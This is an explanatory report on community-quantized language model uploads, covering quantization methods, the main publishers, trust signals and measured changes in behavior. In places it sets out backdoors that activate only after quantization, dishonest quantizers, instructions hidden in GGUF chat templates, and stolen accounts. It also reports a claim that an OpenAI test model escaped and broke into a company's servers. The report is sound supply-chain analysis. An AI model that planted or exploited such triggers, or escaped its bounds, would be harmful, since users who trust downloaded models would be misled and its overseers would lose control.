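# Community quantized model uploads and behavior that appears only after quantization

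## What quantization does and who carries it out

Quantization compresses a neural network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. It matters most to people who run language models on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model, whose numbers anyone may download, releases it at full precision, usually 16 or 32 bits per number. Someone else, often unconnected to the developer, converts that release into a much smaller file and uploads it to a hub, a site for sharing models. The main hub is Hugging Face. Kurt (2026) notes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that most users of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary processors and small graphics cards, run these quantized copies rather than the originals.

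A quantized copy behaves almost, but not exactly, like its source model because quantization slightly changes nearly every number in it. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can exploit this difference. They trained language models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantized. Good test results for the developer's release therefore do not establish how the downloaded copy will behave, and more people have usually handled the copy than the release.

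### Weights, bits and memory

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the computer multiplies its running representation of the text by each layer's weights in turn, so the weights need to stay in memory while the model runs. A weight stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 different values, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16.

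For a model with 8 billion weights the sum is short. At 16 bits each they come to 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. At Q4_K_M, a popular setting that averages 4.89 bits per weight, they come to about 39 billion bits, or 4.9 gigabytes. Real files agree. The guide to llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, at 14.96 GiB (16.1 gigabytes) in 16-bit form and 4.58 GiB (4.9 gigabytes) at Q4_K_M. Kurt, working with the chat version of the same model, measured a reduction of 69.41%. (Elsewhere the guide gives the original size as 32.1 gigabytes, which is the figure for 32-bit weights.)

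Few home computers have a graphics card that can hold 16 gigabytes of weights and still have room for the conversation. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports running a quantized 13-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens a second on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, the weights alone would have needed 26 gigabytes. For larger models, compression determines whether an individual can run them at all. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes 43.1 gigabytes at Q4_K_M and about 140 at 16 bits.

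Quantization also speeds up text generation. The processor reads the weights from memory again for each new token, and Lin and colleagues found that this reading, more than the arithmetic, limits speed when a model serves one user. Quantization leaves fewer bits to read. In llama.cpp's own measurements, the 16-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B generated 29 tokens a second and the Q4_K_M file generated 72. The Q4_K_M file was slightly slower at processing a long prompt (822 tokens a second against 923), because the processor then handles many tokens for each pass over the weights and the arithmetic becomes the limit.

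### Rounding one block

Most quantization methods divide the weights into small blocks and round each block separately. For example, a method might allow four values, -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1, each multiplied by a scale equal to the largest magnitude in the block. For the block (0.90, 0.20, -0.40), the scale is 0.90, so the allowed values are -0.90, -0.30, 0.30 and 0.90. The method rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value, and the file stores the block as (0.90, 0.30, -0.30).

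Storing this on disk takes one scale and a two-bit code per weight that identifies which of the four values applies. When the model runs, the program multiplies each code by the scale to get approximations of the original weights. Two of the three weights have changed by 0.10. The originals can't be recovered from the copy, because a second weight of 0.05 or 0.55 would also have become 0.30.

The example also shows why blocks are small. If the block had contained a fourth weight of 9.00, the scale would have been 9.00, the allowed values would have been -9, -3, 3 and 9, and the original three weights would have become (3, 3, -3). A single large weight reduces the precision of every other weight in its block, so smaller blocks limit how many weights it affects. However, each block needs its own scale, which takes up space. In llama.cpp's 8-bit format, Q8_0, 32 weights share one 16-bit scale,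 which adds half a bit per weight and matches the measured file size of 8.50 bits per weight. By the standard approximation that Kurt uses, one extra bit per weight roughly halves the distance between allowed values and so cuts the expected squared error to about a quarter.

### Fixed rules and searches for the least error

The example uses what Egashira and colleagues call zero-shot quantization, which rounds by a fixed rule without searching for the best scale, using sample data, or measuring how much damage the rounding does. Zero-shot methods include LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4. All three divide each value in a block by the block's largest magnitude and round the result to the nearest entry in a fixed list, and they differ only in the list. They need so little computation that users can quantize a downloaded full-precision model themselves, and Hugging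 Face's widely used Transformers library has such methods built in.

Optimization-based quantization searches for settings that minimize some measure of error. It takes more computing than plain rounding but keeps the model usable at fewer bits. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, compared the two approaches on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, using perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The full-precision model scored 8.34. At 4 bits, rounding every weight to the nearest value raised that to 10.54, while their method, GPTQ, reached 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68. Their plain rounding used one scale for an entire row of weights, which is coarser than the small blocks of NF4 or FP4, so the comparison probably overstates GPTQ's advantage somewhat. Still,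 optimization-based methods do better at low bit counts, which is why most of the files people download are made with them.

GPTQ quantizes a model one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W, and GPTQ looks for a rounded matrix Ŵ that minimizes ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. It rounds the matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset part of the error. If rounding has raised one weight, the algorithm slightly lowers the remaining weights whose inputs tend to rise and fall together with that weight's input. It measures how the inputs vary together using calibration data, which is text that the quantizer (the person or organization making the copy) runs through the model. Frantar and colleagues used 128 excerpts of 2,048 tokens each from randomly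 crawled web pages. On a single data-center graphics card, the procedure took about four hours for OPT-175B and 21 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) is based on the observation that some weights matter far more than others. Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of the language model OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, and its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits, where a channel is the set of weights that share one input. Perplexity fell only to 22.37 when they chose the channels with the largest weights, but to 11.39 when they chose those with the largest activations, the signals that pass through the channels as the model processes text.

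Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor s greater than 1 before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by s afterwards. The scaling itself doesn't change the product. As long as the enlarged weights do not become the biggest in their block, the rounding step stays the same size, so the error in those channels shrinks by a factor of about s. If s is too large, the rounding step grows and increases the error in the rest of the block. AWQ therefore searches for the factors that minimize the difference in each layer's output, and on OPT-6.7B it reached a perplexity of 11.39 with every weight at 3 bits. It uses a small calibration set to measure the average activation size in each channel and the output error. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes AWQ less likely than GPTQ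 to overfit the model to the calibration text the quantizer chose.

GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp reads, and it supports several quantization methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) sort these methods into three families. The older "0" and "1" types, such as Q4_0, are zero-shot. The k-quants, which they describe as the most widely used in practice, search for the scale in each small block that minimizes the error between the original and rounded weights, and need no calibration text. The i-quants, whose names begin with IQ, use calibration text to minimize the difference between the activations of the full-precision and quantized models. They are used mainly for very small files.

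Different formats usually run in different software. GGUF files run in llama.cpp and in Ollama, a popular application for home users. GPTQ and AWQ copies mostly run on graphics cards, in Transformers or in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. The documentation for Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes running a GPTQ copy of its 72-billion-parameter model in both. The tools for making such copies change quickly. According to vLLM's *AutoAWQ* page, Hugging Face has more than 6,500 AWQ models, but the AutoAWQ library, long a common way of producing them, is deprecated, and the recommended successor is LLM Compressor.

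### What the name of a GGUF file tells the user

In the name Q4_K_M, Q stands for quantized and 4 for the nominal number of bits. K marks the k-quant family, which groups weights into superblocks of 256 and divides these into smaller blocks. At 4 bits, each superblock has eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has its own scale and offset, which are also quantized to save space. M stands for medium and refers to the mix of types in the file. Almost all layers in an S (small) file use the nominal type, while M files use a more precise type for more layers, and L (large) files for more still.

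The number in the name is thus a lower bound. Kurt lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, but the finished file comes to 4.89, because the mixture keeps some layers at higher precision. The gap is wider for the smallest k-quants, as llama.cpp's measurements for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| Type | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (16-bit) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 29 |
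| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 51 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 | 59 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 67 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 72 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.67 | 4.36 | 77 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 | 72 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | 80 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.38 | 2.23 | 80 |

Two files with the same label can differ even when both quantizers are honest. The *quantize* tool lets its user set the type of individual groups of weights, leave the output layer unquantized, overwrite metadata and remove whole layers. According to the official GGUF specification, published with ggml (the software library underneath llama.cpp), the mixture of types behind a label depends on the quantizer's own code and can vary between projects.

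The importance matrix, or imatrix, is another source of variation. To make one, the quantizer runs the source model on a text file of their choosing while a llama.cpp tool adds up the squared activations that reach each weight. According to llama.cpp's guide to that tool, these sums are the importance scores. The quantizer passes the result to *quantize*, which rounds most carefully where the scores are high. An imatrix works with both i-quants and k-quants. llama.cpp highly recommends using one, though k-quants do not require it. Qwen's guide advises choosing text that resembles the model's intended use. A different text gives different scores, which can change the values that individual weights are rounded to, so anyone reproducing a copy made with an imatrix needs the same imatrix or the text used to make it.

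### What else is in the file

GGUF is attractive partly because a single file contains everything needed to run a text model. The file holds the weights, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a list of metadata entries. Some of these entries are for the model's origin, including the name of the person who quantized it, the source model and the source model's web address. The specification recommends these entries but doesn't require them, and the person who quantizes the model types them in as plain text.

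The most consequential item in the file besides the weights is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Conversational models learn from text in a fixed layout, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and they work properly only if the software running them reproduces that layout. The template is written in a templating language called Jinja, with loops, conditions and variables. Asbjørn Olling's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* (2026), written for NobodyWho, which develops an engine for running local models, notes that the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long and that an application has to run such a script every time someone adds a message. The file may also name the tokens that tell the software to stop generating and recommend settings for choosing each token.

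### From developer to user

Typically, a developer trains a model and uploads the full-precision weights to a hub. A quantizer downloads them, converts them to GGUF, perhaps computes an imatrix, produces quantized files in a range of sizes, and uploads them to the same hub under a new name. The user picks a size that fits in their computer's memory and opens the file in llama.cpp, Ollama or another application.

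A user can apply a zero-shot quantization method while loading a model, but Egashira and colleagues point out that optimization-based methods take enough resources that one party usually does the work once and distributes the result. Downloading a quantized copy is also more convenient, because a user who wanted to make the 4.9-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 8B at home would first have to download the 16-gigabyte original. The roles of developer, quantizer and user can overlap. A developer may publish quantized copies of its own models, and GGUF-my-repo, a free web tool on Hugging Face, lets people quantize models without any technical setup.

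This arrangement can fail in three places, the earliest being the source model. Whoever trains or modifies that model can prepare its weights so that ordinary, honest quantization makes it harmful. The person who quantizes it is then as much a victim as the user. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al.) assumes this route, with well-meaning community members converting a prepared model and passing it on. Repeating the quantization would not expose the problem, since a faithful repeat produces the same harmful file.

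The quantizer can also be dishonest. They can take a sound source model, retrain or edit its weights before rounding or change them afterwards, and publish the result as a plain copy. A user who compares the published weights with the source weights will find differences even if the quantizer was honest, because rounding changes almost every weight, and honest quantizers use different mixtures and imatrix texts.

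The remaining weak point is the file's non-weight data, which includes the chat template. Anyone who rewrites the template controls the text the model receives at every turn, and can add instructions that the user never typed and most applications never display. The weights can still be identical to those from an untampered quantization of the source model.

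## Who publishes quantized copies and why users trust them

Few users could detect any of these failures in a file they download, so they rely on choosing whom to download from. Since 2023, a fairly small number of well-known accounts have supplied much of what people run.

### TheBloke and the first mass conversions

Tom Jobbins's account, TheBloke, set the pattern. In 2023 people began publishing large numbers of fine-tuned Llama models, which are versions of Meta's models with extra training for some style or task. Jobbins quantized them in bulk and released the results for free. Another quantizer, maddes8cht (2023), wrote in *theBloke's Impact* that users went to the account first because new models appeared there quickly and reliably, with good documentation and in every available variant. maddes8cht knew of no other place with a complete set.

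By then Jobbins could not keep up with demand. Requests took longer, and because most new fine-tuned models derived from Llama and Llama 2, Jobbins mainly quantized those. Copies of models with freer licenses, such as Falcon and MPT, became rare. maddes8cht began quantizing Falcon models, found the process long and tedious, and set up a separate collection for free models only. The work needed no one's approval, and limited equipment was enough to quantize a batch each week. Anyone with a computer, a hub account and some patience could publish quantized models, and still can, including dishonest publishers.

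Jobbins stopped uploading at the end of January 2024 and gives no reason on his profile. His newest repositories (a repository is the page and folder holding one upload) are dated 31 January 2024 and include GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF copies of a model called CapybaraHermes 2.5. People still use his files. The hub has since shown about 1,140 recent downloads for the GGUF copy of CapybaraHermes, 47 for the GPTQ copy and 29 for the AWQ copy.

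### The publishers that followed

Several publishers now share the work, for different reasons. The best-known individual is bartowski. In September 2025, bartowski's Hugging Face profile had 8,204 followers and showed two new models from the previous eight hours. It listed bartowski as research engineer at Arcee AI, which develops language models, and official model curator for LM Studio, a desktop application for running models locally. By June 2026, the profile listed only the Arcee job.

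When one person holds several roles, it is harder to distinguish developers from outside quantizers. The bartowski account hosts quantized copies of SuperNova-Medius, an Arcee model. Arcee's own GGUF release of a smaller model, *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of arcee-lite* on Hugging Face, has a model card (an upload's documentation page) with the same format and nearly the same wording as bartowski's. In such cases, a user who prefers the developer's copy to a third party's may be choosing between files made by the same procedure.

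TensorBlock is a company account with 4,947 models, three listed members and 327 followers. Many of its copies have few downloads. Three that appear next to each other in the list had 6, 40 and 4. One upload is a GGUF conversion of a tiny test model with "tiny-random" in its name. Someone choosing models by hand would be unlikely to pick it, so the conversions are probably automatic, with nobody trying out each result.

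The mradermacher account also publishes quantized copies of little-known models. PromptLayer's *Qwen2.5-14B-Arcee_base-i1-GGUF* describes a typical entry, a set of copies of an Arcee variant of Qwen that range from 3.7 to 12.2 gigabytes. The "i1" in the name marks copies made with an importance matrix. Unsloth, a company best known for its fine-tuning software, publishes quantized copies of major releases. LM Studio runs a community account, lmstudio-community, that supplies models for its application.

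Larger firms also publish quantized copies. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, used LLM Compressor to make a 4-bit copy of Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and published it in a line of "validated and optimized" models. Some developers, including Qwen and Arcee, publish quantized copies of their own models. Users who download those copies don't have to trust an outside quantizer, but they still have to trust the developer and the hub.

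None of these publishers earns money directly from downloads. The founder of quixi.ai, who makes the Dolphin models, told Fortune (2026) that a dollar for every download would have made for a rich life. The publishers rely on salaried jobs, the attention that free copies bring to a company's other products, and free storage. Storage has become a constraint. In a discussion among quantizers on Hugging Face, *QUANTING UPDATE*, one participant reported holding about 50 terabytes of quantized files, mostly in space that Hugging Face had granted. Another reported being billed for private storage, apparently since 1 January 2026. One quantizer planned to delete obsolete copies, and a user worried that old models would become hard to find.

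### How much people download from them

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,500 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. By September there were more than 3 million, and more than 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Many of the models derived from a popular release are quantized copies. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 18 models derived directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, of which 13 were quantizations and five were fine-tuned versions.

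Community versions of a model can quickly draw more downloads than the original. DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in January 2025. According to a post on bartowski's activity page, DeepSeek's own repositories drew 540,000 downloads in the first week, while more than 550 community models derived from them drew 2.5 million. The most popular of these was a GGUF copy by bartowski. The community total includes every kind of derivative, so it overstates the demand for quantized copies alone.

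*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025, some 2.2 billion downloads. Among models created in the last year of that period, lmstudio-community, which trains no models, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, the largest share of any account. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. Together with two other repackagers, comfy (mainly image and video models) and mlx-community (models for Apple computers), lmstudio-community accounted for over 22%.

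In the same study, quantized models made up only 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024 and 1.1% in 2023. Both this figure and the 22% can be right because they count different things. The 22% covers everything three publishers uploaded, including files they only converted to another format. The 12.2% covers quantized models from any publisher, but it comes from a sample of 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. The sample probably misses a good deal of quantization, because quantized copies of one source model are usually spread over several publishers' repositories and many of these never reach the top 200.

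Other choices move the shares further:

- **Repeat downloads.** Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The public counters on the hub are cruder. Software that tests itself automatically can fetch the same model over and over, as vLLM does with a small and otherwise little-used model, OPT-125M.
- **Age of the model.** Models from before 2023 still collect large numbers of automatic downloads. Counting those makes every newer publisher look smaller, so for most purposes the study counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.
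- **Credit.** A download of bartowski's copy of a Qwen model can count for bartowski or for Qwen. Some of the study's charts trace each download back to the base model's developer, and in these the quantizers' share passes to the firms whose models they copied.

Crediting downloads to whoever uploaded the file suits a question about trust, because that person had the chance to alter it. The figures still cover only the hub, so they exclude downloads from Ollama's own model library.

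In August 2026, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads over 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights. The other 198 came from 61 publishers, and 165 of those repositories held text or multimodal language models. An attacker who wanted to reach many users with an altered file would therefore have a fairly small number of accounts to target.

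### What each trust signal establishes

The signal people use most is the account name, which shows that the uploader controlled that account at the time. A cryptographic signature would make this evidence harder to forge, and companies have begun signing their model releases. However, Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on a quantized file only ties it to the holder of a key. A dishonest quantizer can still put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The developer's signature doesn't help either, because it covers the full-precision weights and the user is running a quantized copy.

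Download counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that people or programs have fetched the file. Wu and colleagues note that they include automatic retrievals. Likes, which require a person to click, correlate only loosely with downloads. Across 66,909 models, the rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Quantized models showed contrasting patterns on the two measures. Most repositories have hardly any likes. After Wu and colleagues excluded recent uploads and small repositories, 93% of the remaining 967,002 had fewer than two. Popular models also tend to gain more users, since search results can be sorted by either number and the models at the top are easier to find. A large audience makes it more likely that someone will report an obvious fault, but it gives much less protection against behavior that appears only in circumstances the attacker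 has chosen.

A quantized repository can also carry a tag linking it to its source model. *gguf stats* on Hugging Face, a dataset of GGUF repositories, lists one copy of the image generator FLUX.1-dev with the tag "base_model:quantized:" followed by the generator's name. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from such tags. The tag helps users find the original, but the uploader declares the relationship in metadata they control, and a retrained model could carry the same tag.

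A good model card gives details specific enough for someone else to try to check, though they are still only the publisher's word. *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of SuperNova-Medius*, bartowski's card for the Arcee model mentioned above, names the llama.cpp release used (b3901), links to the original model and to the text used to compute the imatrix, and gives the correct prompt format. Such cards are unusual. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of 1.86 million models had any card at all, and that cards tend to become shorter and more reliant on templates as one model is derived from another. Of the 198 popular GGUF repositories, only 19 had cards naming the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those followed two publishers' standard templates. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards with more code examples. Users might therefore take a long card as a sign of quality,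 but an impostor could easily copy one.

Speed helped build TheBloke's reputation, and users still favor whoever uploads a new model first. A fast upload shows that the publisher follows releases closely and converts models efficiently, but hardly anyone has used the copy yet. If the conversion software handles a new model incorrectly, the first copies will contain the fault.

Recommendations inside an application are the hardest to evaluate because the user may not notice them. LM Studio's developers have proposed a standard file, model.yaml, for describing models. In an example that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *6 posts tagged "lm-studio"*, the model is named "mistralai/mistral-small-3.2", after its developer, Mistral, but the weights come from lmstudio-community. Someone who picks the model by name would see Mistral's name and receive LM Studio's copy. LM Studio stands behind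 that copy, which gives users some reason to trust it, since the company would suffer if its own copies were bad.

The hub also provides ready-made commands for running a copy, without endorsing it. The page for bartowski's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, for example, has commands for llama.cpp, Docker, vLLM and other programs. A user pastes one line and the program downloads the file. The line includes the account, the repository and the quantization type, Q4_K_M, but no fingerprint of the file, so the program downloads whatever is stored under that name at the time.

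### The case for trusting established quantizers

Unlike a new account with one upload, an established quantizer has a public record of hundreds or thousands of files, which many people use every day and some examine closely. Someone like bartowski also has an employer and a professional reputation to lose.

Established quantizers also tend to deal with faults publicly. In December 2024, bartowski (2024) warned in *Old mixtral model quants may be broken!* that a change to llama.cpp's loading code had ended support for some older copies of Mixtral, and offered to remake any that people reported. bartowski also required users to request access to new copies of GLM models while a fix to llama.cpp was in progress, which kept people from downloading a faulty file without warning.

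Some publishers also release the materials they used to make the quantized files. In the four bartowski repositories that Liu and Tsai studied most closely, the account had uploaded the full-precision GGUF and the imatrix alongside the quantized files, and the model cards named the llama.cpp release. Of all 198 repositories in the sample, 111 included a full-precision GGUF. If public weights from the declared source model also count, 148 had retrievable weights, along with a retrievable imatrix if they recorded using one. These materials alone are rarely enough to reproduce a file exactly, but they support trust partly by making it easier for others to catch a substitution.

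A quantizer's good record is strong evidence against carelessness and fair evidence against fraud by the publisher. But it mainly reflects obvious faults, because users notice and complain when a copy fails to load or writes nonsense. They are much less likely to notice a model that behaves normally except on a rare subject or phrase. A good record also doesn't protect users from a source model that someone has prepared to turn harmful when quantized.

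### What the hub checks, and account security

Hugging Face labels a file "Safe" when its scanners find no known malicious code in it. In the file list of Tanvir1337's *thebloke-quantized-models*, a small web application hosted on the hub, the label appears beside the program, a settings file and a 305-byte text file. Scan coverage has been uneven. A public record from Protect AI, a company that scans models on the hub, lists versions of TheBloke's GGUF files with scan dates from October 2024 onward, at least nine months after Jobbins stopped uploading. One version is marked "Never scanned".

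Malware scanners look for code that would harm the computer. Some older model formats can contain such code and run it as soon as the user opens the file. The weights in a GGUF file are only numbers, and no individual number is malicious even after someone retrains or edits the model, so a scanner has no signature to match. A scanner can read the chat template, but an attacker may be able to hide instructions there using only ordinary English and template commands that legitimate files also contain.

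The hub's written rules have a similar gap. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but moderators can apply it only if someone knows what a model was designed for. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up similar models from the same uploader. In July the hub had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. These uploaders disclosed their changes, whereas a publisher who labels an altered model as a plain quantized copy gives moderators much less to act on.

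Because users rely so heavily on account names to decide what to trust, an attacker might prefer to steal an established account rather than build a new one. With a quantizer's password or access token, the attacker could replace a file in a popular repository while keeping its followers, download count and model card. Users who already had the old file would be safe, but anyone who ran the pasted command on a new computer would get the replacement. Dormant accounts such as TheBloke's are attractive targets because people still download from them and the owner may be slow to notice a change.

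Abandoned account names are a related risk. A repository's address consists of the account name and the model name. If an owner deletes or renames the account and the hub lets a stranger register the old name, the stranger can recreate the repositories at the same addresses, and old tutorials, scripts and application settings will lead to the new files. TheBloke's account still exists, so nobody else can register its name. Quantizers are considering deleting individual repositories to save storage, but they would keep their account names.

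An intruder who controlled the hub's storage could replace files without a publisher's password. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident in July 2026, and CNN reported that an OpenAI test model had escaped and broken into a company's servers. Masnick and Moody's page of Hugging Face stories at Techdirt lists both. A user who records a file's fingerprint and a specific version of the repository can guard against some changes made after the first download, but not against a file that was bad from the start.

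### Who owns the hub

Hugging Face is still independent, but it has agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the deal on 3 September 2026. Nvidia had already invested in Hugging Face in 2023. According to Fortune, Hugging Face turned down another $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because the investment would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted to keep the platform independent.

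Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. In late October, the US Justice Department was examining whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). As of 4 December, the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

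Huang promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. The second promise matters for quantized copies because many people want them in order to run models on ordinary processors or other makers' chips. Huang therefore promised uploaders continuity rather than new restrictions, and the change that quantizers have complained about is the storage billing.

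The team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Willison (2026) noted the move with some optimism, citing the company's good record with its Transformers library. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face closes, Nvidia will own the main site where people publish GGUF files and employ the developers of the main program that makes and runs them.

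## What ordinary quantization changes in a model's behavior

Quantization slightly changes a model's behavior even when the uploader is honest and the source model is sound. At 4 bits, the usual choice, average scores barely move but many individual answers change. Below 4 bits, some small models stop working altogether. Anyone looking for planted behavior has to distinguish it from these ordinary changes.

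### How rounding errors reach the answer

Each number a layer outputs is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, often with thousands of terms. After quantization, nearly every weight is a little too high or too low, so most of the errors cancel in the sum. If the errors are independent, 4,096 of them add up to about 64 times a typical error. The next layer multiplies these slightly wrong outputs by its own slightly wrong weights, and the errors build up through several dozen layers.

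The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and quantization shifts those probabilities. A small shift has no visible effect if the original model gave its top token 90% and the second 5%, but it may reverse their order if the split was 41% to 39%. One changed token can alter the rest of a long answer, because the model generates each new token based on the ones before it.

Probabilities can therefore change considerably without changing the answer. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on yes-or-no questions. Quantization to 4 bits changed the gap between the scores for yes and no more than quantization to 8 bits did, but only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit GPTQ copies lost the most confidence in the correct answer where the full-precision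 model had little to begin with.

### Why a flat score can hide changed answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared quantized models with their originals question by question. In their main comparison, six quantization schemes changed accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by no more than about 2%. GPTQ at 8 bits also left nearly every individual answer unchanged. The other five changed many answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of the total. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips.

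*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the flip rate is the sum of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes, whereas the change in accuracy is the difference between them. It is surprising that the two nearly cancel, because on a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes may be replaced by another wrong one.

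Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right answers.

Suppose a model with those rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. After quantization, 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If 40% of those 53 become correct, the model gains 21 right answers and its score falls from 600 to 591. Its accuracy drops by only 0.9 percentage points, although 51 answers switched between right and wrong.

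Harder tasks produced more flips. The same 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU, depending on the model, but only 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. Larger models had fewer flips, though 3 to 8% of Llama 2 70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits. Perplexity has the same weakness as accuracy, because lower probabilities for some tokens offset higher ones for others. Many answers could therefore have changed even though GPTQ's perplexity at 4 bits is close to the original model's.

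Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough for someone whose task closely resembles the benchmark. But in open-ended conversation, they found that models with many flips were significantly worse than the originals. Some flips would have happened without quantization, since a restart or a different program can change a borderline answer. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips above this background level. A flip rate that includes the background flips somewhat overstates the effect of quantization.

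### Refusals, truthfulness and bias

GPTQ and AWQ include no step aimed at preserving refusals, and their calibration text is usually general prose. People have to measure whether a model still declines harmful requests after quantization.

Hong and colleagues systematically studied how quantization changes a model's behavior in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). Li, Zhu and colleagues summarize the results in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026): 4-bit quantization largely preserves trustworthiness, but good scores on ordinary tasks can conceal remaining risks. Newer measurements support both findings.

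*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored small models on ethics, privacy, robustness to misleading input, and fairness. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.2% at full precision, 54.8% with 4-bit AWQ and 55.3% with 4-bit GPTQ. Even at 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter version's average by only 1.6 points. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with AWQ. But individual scores can change a lot while the average barely moves. The 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B matched the original's overall score almost exactly, because its fairness score rose by 13 points while robustness fell by 8 and privacy by 4.

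Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the common shortcut of checking a quantized copy's quality and assuming that its safety has held up too. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Seven of those nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies, of which the study tested 11. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points while a measure of similarity to reference answers rose by 8.

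An AI judge's labels gave somewhat smaller changes. By that measure, the largest change for any model in each format was:

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |

This is reassuring for people who use the popular GGUF types, but it doesn't show that AWQ and GPTQ are always so damaging. The biggest losses came from Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2, both with fewer than 3 billion parameters, while Mistral 7B lost 12 to 16 points. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found even smaller effects in other models using MultiJail, a set of prompts that try to draw out harmful answers. On the English prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave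 safe responses 83.3% of the time at full precision, 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ, each with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Gemma 7B became very slightly safer with both methods.

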